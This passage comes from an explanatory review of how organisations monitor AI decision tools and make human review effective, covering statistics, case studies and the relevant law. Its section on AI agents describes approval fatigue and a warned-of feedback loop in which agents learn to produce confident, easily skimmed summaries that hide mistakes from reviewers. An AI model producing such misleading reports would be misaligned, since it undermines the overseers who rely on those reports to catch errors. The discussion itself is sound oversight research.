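Suppose recruiters look at 80% of applications from one group and 40% from another. In both groups they advance a quarter of the people they look at, and half of those succeed. The recorded success rates are then 10% and 5% of all applications, although the groups did equally well once recruiters looked at them. A model trained on these figures would rank the second group lower, and recruiters would then look at even fewer of its applications. The review recommends recording later outcomes as missing for people who never advanced.

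Statisticians often deal with missing outcomes by giving extra weight to observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones. This requires records of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers when these conditions hold and only partial answers when they don't. In hiring, the records are incomplete if they leave out an interviewer's impression of an applicant. If a firm never hires people without a degree, it has no such employees to give extra weight to.

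In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with the decisions on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but the labels would reproduce any prejudice the experts share.

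### Random audit samples

Labels are more dependable when they come from a random sample of cases, chosen regardless of what the model predicted. DWP's checks on low-risk requests work this way. In the fraud example, suppose the agency investigates 200 of the remaining 9,500 claims at random and finds four fraudulent ones. That suggests about 190 missed cases and a sensitivity of 44%. Because this estimate is based on only four fraudulent claims, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed fraud runs from about 0.5% to 5%, and sensitivity could be between roughly 25% and 75%.

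The sample should include both accepted and rejected cases. For example, some hospitals may use a second AI model to judge clinical AI outputs before staff see them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review outputs the judge rejects as well as those it accepts, because the judge's scoring criteria may miss the relevant harm.

Having experts label the cases about which the model is least certain can take more effort than having them label cases at random. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting tool in use, simulated both approaches. Labelling the most uncertain CVs brought the committee's total effort to 82% of the pool, compared with 69% for random labelling and 65% for no labelling. However, it never dropped a relevant CV, while random labelling lost 3% to 4% of them. These labels concerned the relevance of a CV,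 which is much easier to find out than how the applicant would perform in the job.

Random audits also burden people. An honest claimant whose claim is sampled may wait longer for money. To learn how rejected applicants would have performed, an employer would have to hire some people it expected to fail. Interviewing a random few of the rejected applicants costs less, but it provides an interviewer's opinion rather than a work record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes that organisations rarely have a representative sample for evaluation.

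### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Differences between reviewers' decisions can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a person unlabelled under one decision-maker might have received a label under another. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction.

Suppose two hiring managers are each randomly assigned 100 applicants. The lenient manager hires 50. The strict manager hires 30, of whom nine leave within a year. An analyst removes the 20 lenient hires that the model rated lowest, leaving 30 people whose outcomes are known. If six of them left within a year, the model's selection did better than the strict manager's at the same hiring rate, though with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

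The comparison is valid only if the managers receive similar applicants and don't affect the outcome in other ways, such as by training their recruits differently. It also leaves out the 50 people whom the lenient manager rejected, so it works best when that manager accepts nearly everyone. The method exposes nobody to a new experiment, but it relies on an existing unfairness, since an applicant's chances depended on who read the application.

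Statisticians are still improving these methods. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with more rigorous and efficient estimates, which they demonstrated in criminal justice.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. Twenty patients still get worse, and the 20 whom treatment protected are recorded as false alarms. The observed precision is therefore 20%, although the warning was right for 40% of the patients.

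This is an example of performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome by changing what people do. A more effective treatment makes the model look worse. If staff began ignoring the alerts, observed precision would rise to 40%, which would look like an improvement even though more patients were deteriorating. A change in how staff respond can also hide a real decline. If true precision fell from 40% to 25% while staff responded less often, so that treatment prevented only a fifth of deteriorations, observed precision would stay at 20%.

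Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, using a hypothetical model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission. If clinicians arrange follow-up mainly for patients with high scores, observed precision is too low. The share of negative predictions that prove correct is too high, because patients without follow-up tend to be at lower risk.

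Acting on a prediction can make it more likely to come true. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give the example of a lender that charges more interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. The model then appears more accurate than it would have been if the lender had ignored it.

### Retraining on treated patients

Performativity does more damage when a hospital retrains its model on the resulting records. Suppose staff treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, and treatment again halves the risk:

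| | Patients with fast breathing | Patients with a mild fever |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under ordinary care | 40% | 25% |
| First model's prediction | 40%: staff treat | 25%: staff do not treat |
| Deterioration on record | 20% | 25% |
| Retrained model's prediction | 20%: staff do not treat | 25%: staff do not treat |
| Deterioration after retraining | 40% | 25% |

The new model ranks the patients with fast breathing as the safer group because its training data included their outcomes but not the treatment they had received. Staff stop treating them, and deterioration in that group doubles. Retraining again would bring the warning back, and the next retraining would remove it.

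Gower-Winter and Krempl cite research by Liley and colleagues showing that naive updating can degrade a model in this way. They also describe work by Adam and colleagues in which heavy reliance on a model led to more false positives after retraining.

When treatment changes the outcome, one option is to record who was treated and retrain the model only on those who were not. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated this in a population that did not change. A simple model stayed well calibrated, and false alarms were close to the intended rate of 10%. A more complex model was harder to keep calibrated and triggered alarms in 19% of runs.

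### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can find out what happens to patients without an alert by withholding some alerts at random. Suppose it withholds the alert for 100 of 1,000 high-risk patients. If about 40 of the 100 deteriorate, the model's precision under ordinary care is about 40%. Because the 100 were chosen at random, the estimate does not depend on having recorded everything that influences treatment.

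Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a similar experiment before anyone trains a model. Investigators assign predictions by the equivalent of a coin toss, and a difference in outcomes between the two groups shows that the predictions affect what happens. In the simplest case, the number of people required in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates in the two groups and 3.841 corresponds to a 5% significance level. For rates of 40% and 20%, N is about 40. For 40% and 35%, it is about 720. These are bare minimums, because at this size the expected difference only just reaches significance and a real effect would go undetected about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the larger effect takes about 82 people per group.

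In a hospital, about 33 of the 82 patients without alerts would deteriorate, compared with 16 of the 82 with them. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once there is good evidence that treatment works, but easier while doctors don't know whether it does. Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as the Stanford evaluation did, avoids deliberately withholding alerts, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

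Randomising treatment can either speed up or delay alarms. In 2023, Feng and colleagues compared monitoring methods in 12 simulated settings. Randomising helped when the change affected outcomes among patients who received follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes among patients who did not, because it left fewer patients without follow-up. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest method and sometimes among the slowest.

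### Adjusting for treatment without an experiment

If randomisation is unacceptable, a hospital can monitor only the patients who received ordinary care. Feng and colleagues (2022) showed that this gives valid results for measures such as calibration if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same score and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. The second is that any bias from clinicians using unrecorded information stays constant.

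For example, 40% of all patients with a certain score might deteriorate under ordinary care. If clinicians treat the sicker ones, the rate among those left untreated might be only 30%. As long as this ten-point gap stays constant, a rise from 30% to 35% among untreated patients means a rise from 40% to 45% overall. But clinicians who come to distrust the model may rely more on their own impressions, which changes the gap. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, this happened just as the model's performance declined, and the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

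A model can also be harder to monitor when clinicians trust it too much. In another simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change in risk was concentrated among high-risk patients, alarms came much later because few of these patients went untreated. The hospital therefore had the least informative data on the patients it most needed to know about.

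In the 2023 simulations, the most powerful method checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients. It detected changes about equally well with and without randomisation, but without randomisation it assumes that the records contain every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. Its alarms are also harder to interpret, because a small group for which the model was never well calibrated can trigger them.

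### Measuring what staff do

Process measures are available sooner than outcomes. A hospital can count how many alerts led to a bedside meeting and measure how quickly treatment began. An agency can count how often caseworkers opened the evidence before deciding. Collecting this data doesn't require withholding help from anyone, though it does require watching staff more closely.

Relying on these process measures means assuming that the recorded action helps, which requires separate evidence. Staff may respond promptly to every alert even if most alerts are wrong, or hold a brief meeting just so that it gets counted. Process measures are more useful when read alongside outcomes. If observed precision halves in the month that staff start treating flagged patients much sooner, better care is a plausible explanation. If the staff's response has not changed, the hospital has more reason to suspect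 the model.

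## Arguments for a human reviewer and the conditions review must meet

Monitoring may show that a model is wrong about one applicant in 50 without showing which applicants. Human review is meant to find those errors by having someone look at individual cases. But people also want a human involved for reasons that have little to do with catching errors, and a form of review that serves one purpose may not serve another.

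### Four reasons for a human check

The most familiar argument for a human reviewer is that they can correct the system's errors. For example, a nurse who receives an alert can walk to the bedside and see that a sensor has slipped off.

A reviewer may also know facts that the model lacks. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that people can bend a rule when a case calls for it, consider factors a machine leaves out, and handle unfamiliar situations. A driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one. In a benefits office, a caseworker might learn from a phone call that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. If the record shows only that she missed it, a model relying on the record can't take the reason into account, however good its analysis.

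A human reviewer can also be held responsible for a decision. A rejected applicant can ask a hiring manager for reasons, and the employer can discipline a manager who decides carelessly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, criticises how blame falls on the people who operate automated systems, but accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society as people can.

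The last reason is respect for the person judged. On this view, someone facing a serious decision is owed another person's attention, even if it would not change the outcome. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) cites philosophical work arguing that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites studies in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising.

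### What job seekers value

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to separate job seekers' wish for fewer mistakes from their wish for a proper procedure. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems' features varied at random, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

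| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that job seekers chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
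| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued re-review about equally at every error rate, and the 90% confidence interval ruled out a change of more than three points in either direction. If they wanted re-review only to reverse mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. For example, if it rescued half of the people wrongly rejected, it would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 at a 30% error rate. The advantage of having a human involved did not grow with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points at 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%, and whether the final drop is statistically significant depends on the model used to analyse it.

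Job seekers preferred AI that only makes suggestions by just three points over AI that screens applications first, and the gap did not widen as errors increased. This result is also hard to explain by error correction, because when the AI screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects.

These results count against the idea that applicants value procedure only for the errors it corrects, but they don't establish that respect is the explanation. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so there were always errors to correct. The job seekers did not know how well re-review worked, and may have trusted it less in a system that made more errors. Their choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort.

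*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, warns that adding a person can make people more willing to accept an AI system even if that person improves nothing. An organisation could therefore gain trust by appointing a reviewer who has no power to change decisions.

### Flawed systems and misplaced blame

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research contradicts this. The policies also do harm, because an agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can point instead to the official who makes the final decision.

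Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it may not change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be accurate and fair, which the judge's discretion does not make it.

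Oversight policies can also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Elish calls these operators a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Elish applies the idea to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly to the stall that followed. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to Airbus, which already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in planes where they mainly supervised automation. Elish acknowledges that the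 pilots made mistakes but argues that they received more of the blame than their limited control justified.

This argument concerns public perception, not legal liability, and it rests on a handful of accidents. Elish also describes an exception in which the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame.

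One reply to Green is that people do sometimes catch errors. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Green also doesn't want algorithms to run without reviewers. Green proposes that an agency should first justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and obtain public approval. An advocate of review could accept this demand to test it.

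*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues instead that good oversight depends on professionals' relationships with one another, with developers, and with the people affected, which makes the lone reviewer the wrong thing to study. The account is theoretical, but it fits the earlier recruitment example, in which the hiring manager and the technician each knew half of the problem.

Neither reply answers Green's objection to systems that are unjust even when they are accurate. If it is wrong for the police to use facial recognition at all, a reviewer who corrects every false match only makes the practice harder to oppose.

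### When review adds more errors than it removes

Another objection is that a reviewer can make an accurate system worse. An In-Mind article gives the hypothetical example of an AI tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, supervised by doctors who would diagnose 80% correctly on their own. It is not obvious that those doctors could pick out the tool's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues cite a proposal to ban human involvement where it would add error and bias, though in 2023 they knew of no law that imposed such a ban.

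A less accurate reviewer can still help if they make different mistakes from the AI. Whether they do help is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers in 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones:

| | AI was wrong | AI was right | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer reverses the answer | 120 | 490 | 610 |
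| Errors after review | 80 | 490 | 570 |

The reviewer catches most of the AI's errors, but total errors still rise from 200 to 570. The AI gives so many correct answers that reversing even a small share of them adds more errors than the corrections remove.

Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of wrong answers the reviewer catches, and f the share of right answers the reviewer wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is e(1 − h) + f(1 − e). This is lower than e only if

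f(1 − e) < he.

For the reviewer in the example to reduce errors, f would have to be below about 1.2%. With f unchanged, the reviewer would reduce errors if the AI's error rate were above f / (h + f), or about 7.7%. If the AI were wrong 20% of the time, this reviewer would cut errors from 2,000 to 1,200.

The formula counts all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the 10,000 cases are patients, 500 of whom are ill, and the AI's 200 errors consist of 100 missed illnesses and 100 false alarms. The reviewer's rates are as before:

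| | Missed illnesses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer corrects | 60 | 60 |
| Reviewer adds | 20 | 470 |
| After review | 60 | 510 |

Review prevents 40 missed illnesses at the price of 410 extra false alarms. If a missed illness does more than about ten times the harm of a false alarm, review is worthwhile even though total errors have nearly tripled. More generally, the condition becomes

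c₁ × f(1 − e) < c₂ × he,

where c₁ is the average cost of the errors that the reviewer adds and c₂ is the average cost of those they correct. A benefits agency that regards a wrongful accusation of fraud as far worse than a small overpayment would weigh the same kinds of error the other way round.

The reviewer's time also costs money, which is a reason to review some outputs and not others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worth its cost when

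q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the probability that an output is correct, r is the error rate that remains after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. If a review costs £4, an error costs £200 and 3% of reviewed outputs are still wrong, staff should check anything less than 95% likely to be correct. If an error costs only £20, the threshold falls to 77%. The rule depends on well-calibrated probabilities, and it cannot direct a reviewer to an error about which the model is confident.

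### Why rare errors escape notice

The catch rate, which the formula treats as fixed, can fall as the AI improves. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day will see about one error a day if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and about one a month if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that this bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational to turn attention to other work. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

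Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and, as a result, the reviewer catches 30% of its errors instead of 60%. Review now reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than 0.15% of correct answers. Before the change, the limit was 1.2%.

Lack of time has a similar effect. If 10,000 cases need six minutes each, proper review takes 1,000 hours. With 250 hours available, staff must skip three-quarters of the cases or spend 90 seconds on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the time examiners have for each application. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

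The AI can also appear to improve when review gets worse. If it makes 200 errors, an attentive reviewer who catches 60% of them will report 120, while a tired one who catches 20% will report 40. An organisation that counts only reported errors would conclude that its system was making a third as many errors as before.

### Two tests of success

One test of a reviewed system is whether the human with the AI beats the AI alone. A weaker test is whether the human with the AI does at least as well as the human alone. Suppose an unaided reviewer would have made 1,000 errors in the 10,000 cases above. The AI alone made 200 errors and the human with the AI made 570, so the combination passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one.

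The right test of human review depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If it would automate the decision, it needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the AI alone. If staff would decide without AI, comparing the results with their unaided performance shows whether the tool has made decisions worse. But a reviewer who copied an accurate AI would pass this second, weaker test, so passing it doesn't show that the reviewer is catching errors.

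Policymakers often assume that combining a human with a machine will give them the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. However, in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI.

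That makes the stronger test difficult to pass, but the averages don't show whether a particular form of review works, because results varied widely and the experiments covered creative work as well as decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues also used AI agents to select the papers and extract the data, with only small human checks. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this was a correlation and may have other causes.

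Neither test covers responsibility or respect. An organisation might reasonably accept a few more errors so that a claimant can speak to someone with the power to change the decision, but it should then be open about the extra errors.

### Four conditions for effective review

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks. The table shows how these apply to a hypothetical recruiter who receives a ranked list of 400 applicants and can interview 20.

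| Condition | Definition | How the recruiter could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a real difference to the system or its effects | The software has already sent rejections to everyone below 50th place |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risks and what would reduce them | The recruiter sees scores but not the applications, or doesn't know that poor audio lowers a score |
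| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through | The recruiter is too exhausted to concentrate on the applications |
| Fitting intentions | Intentions that suit the role, here a wish to reduce risks while weighing other people's interests | The recruiter's bonus depends on filling the post quickly |

Formal authority alone does not give a reviewer causal power. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override its choices, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

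Improving one condition can weaken another. A recruiter who sees the model's ranking first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Hiding the ranking protects independent judgement, but then the recruiter can't watch for the model's known faults. Requiring recruiters to explain their decisions may make them more careful, but if only overrides require a written report, they have a reason to leave a doubtful ranking alone.

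Even a conscientious recruiter can have conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who appear less suitable, the manager cannot fully do both.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This helps explain what is wrong with a moral crumple zone, where someone is blamed for harm they lacked the power or knowledge to prevent. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Sterz and colleagues also allow for shared responsibility, so an employer that gives a recruiter one afternoon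 to review 400 applications does not escape blame by naming the recruiter as overseer.

The conditions help identify why review fails, but they do not specify how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because different settings require different amounts. An organisation therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add.

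### Reviewing AI agents

The conditions are harder to meet when the system is an AI agent. An agent handling a benefit claim might request bank records, write to an employer and draft a refusal. If the reviewer reads only the draft, they may not notice that the agent contacted the wrong employer, but if they have to approve every step, they may face dozens of requests for a single claim.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this work wears down the abilities it requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely (approval fatigue), and long reliance on automation may also erode their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not shown in an experiment. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training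 will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make mistakes harder for the next reviewer to spot.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs would help. They agree, but point out that a better interface cannot fix long shifts or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The third is that better-aligned agents, which more reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences won't help if tired people prefer the wrong things. This last point is persuasive, but it applies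 only where developers train on tired reviewers' approvals without checking them against an independent measure.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action an agent takes, so it recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The benefits agency might let the agent request records freely but require a caseworker to decide on any refusal. The paper also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would reduce approval fatigue, but reviewers would see fewer of the agent's actions and errors. The agency would need to audit a random sample of the actions taken without approval to check whether the agent was still reliable.

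## What the law requires of monitoring and human review

Some laws apply to an AI system based on its purpose, whether or not a person checks its output. The EU's AI Act covers hiring software on this basis and also requires human oversight. However, the strictest rules in European and British data protection law, and California's rules on automated decisions, apply only when no human is properly involved. An organisation can therefore avoid those rules by adding a reviewer, so it matters how each law defines a real review. Most of these laws cover monitoring in much less detail.

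### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI. They include filtering job applications and assessing eligibility for public benefits. AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

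- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A recruiter could have all these abilities and still accept every ranking. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, it requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

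Article 26 sets duties for deployers, such as employers that use an AI system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to believe that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article does not specify how much time reviewers need.

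The provider has the main duty to monitor. Under Article 72, it must have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, to check whether the system still complies with the law. Much of this data has to come from deployers. The article doesn't specify a sample size, a statistical test or the largest acceptable decline, so a provider could have a plan and still check too few labelled cases to notice a decline for months. A plan also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels.

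These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Outside the public sector, the rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly.

Adding a human reviewer does little to help a provider avoid the AI Act's high-risk category. A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and predicting how well applicants would do a job counts as profiling.

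### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

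Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but received only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

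The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not taken and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

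The ruling makes the override rate relevant evidence. A lender that refuses 99% of applicants with poor scores is clearly relying on the score, but the judgment sets no threshold for less obvious cases. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells ratings of job applicants, since employers also use such ratings to decide whether to enter into a contract.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Under the proposed wording, it would still matter whether a decision was solely automated. This proposal is separate from the one that became Regulation 2026/1744.

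The UK has already rewritten its version of the rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which added Article 22A to UK data protection law. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow most solely automated decisions as long as people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

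The act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts. Under existing guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to depart from it. The regulator put this guidance under review after the act passed.

### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A system falls outside this definition if a human reviewer:

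1. knows how to interpret and use the output;
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
3. has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who simply approves a ranking does not meet the second condition. If the recruiter reads the applications properly, the system can fall outside the rules, and the employer then does not have to give applicants any of the notices or rights that the rules create for ADMT.

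Critics of an earlier draft feared that the definition would cover ordinary business software and tools that assist people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final, narrower definition leaves out software that only assists a human decision.

Even when the rules apply, an applicant may not be able to demand a human decision. A business must generally let people either opt out of ADMT or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes that an employer is exempt if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and do not cover public benefits.

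### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's new law also starts on 1 January 2027, but it covers systems that assist a human as well as those that replace one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

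Outsiders struggle to prove that a score affected a recruiter's choice, so the state's rules, which the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, shift the burden of proof to the employer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rule that an output such as a score or ranking is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the employer reviews it before or during the process. In the rules' own example, the presumption applies even though a hiring manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate, because the manager also sees each candidate's AI score.

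The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager independently analysed substantial information other than the score. The manager must also have had the time, expertise and authority to conduct a separate review. The manager in the example could probably meet this standard if the employer kept evidence of the review. A manager who hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not meet it.

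These requirements cover more of the conditions for effective review than California's test does, because they include time for the review. But the rules also accept evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output. This could encourage employers to override a few recommendations just to create that evidence, even when the software is right.

If the presumption stands, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then request a human review, which the employer must confirm within 10 days and complete within 45. Under the act, the reviewer must have training and authority, understand the system's main factors and limitations, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the rules also forbid the use of AI to assist this review.

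The act requires such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could give employers with many applicants grounds to refuse. It also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could hurt their chances as much as a low score, yet the recruiter might see no reason to check it.

Colorado has also weakened its monitoring requirements. Its new act drops the risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care that the state's 2024 law would have required, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Developers must still give deployers instructions for monitoring. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that the instructions explain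 how to analyse both aggregate data and individual outputs. But the act does not explicitly require deployers to carry out the monitoring.

### Objections and enforcement in Colorado

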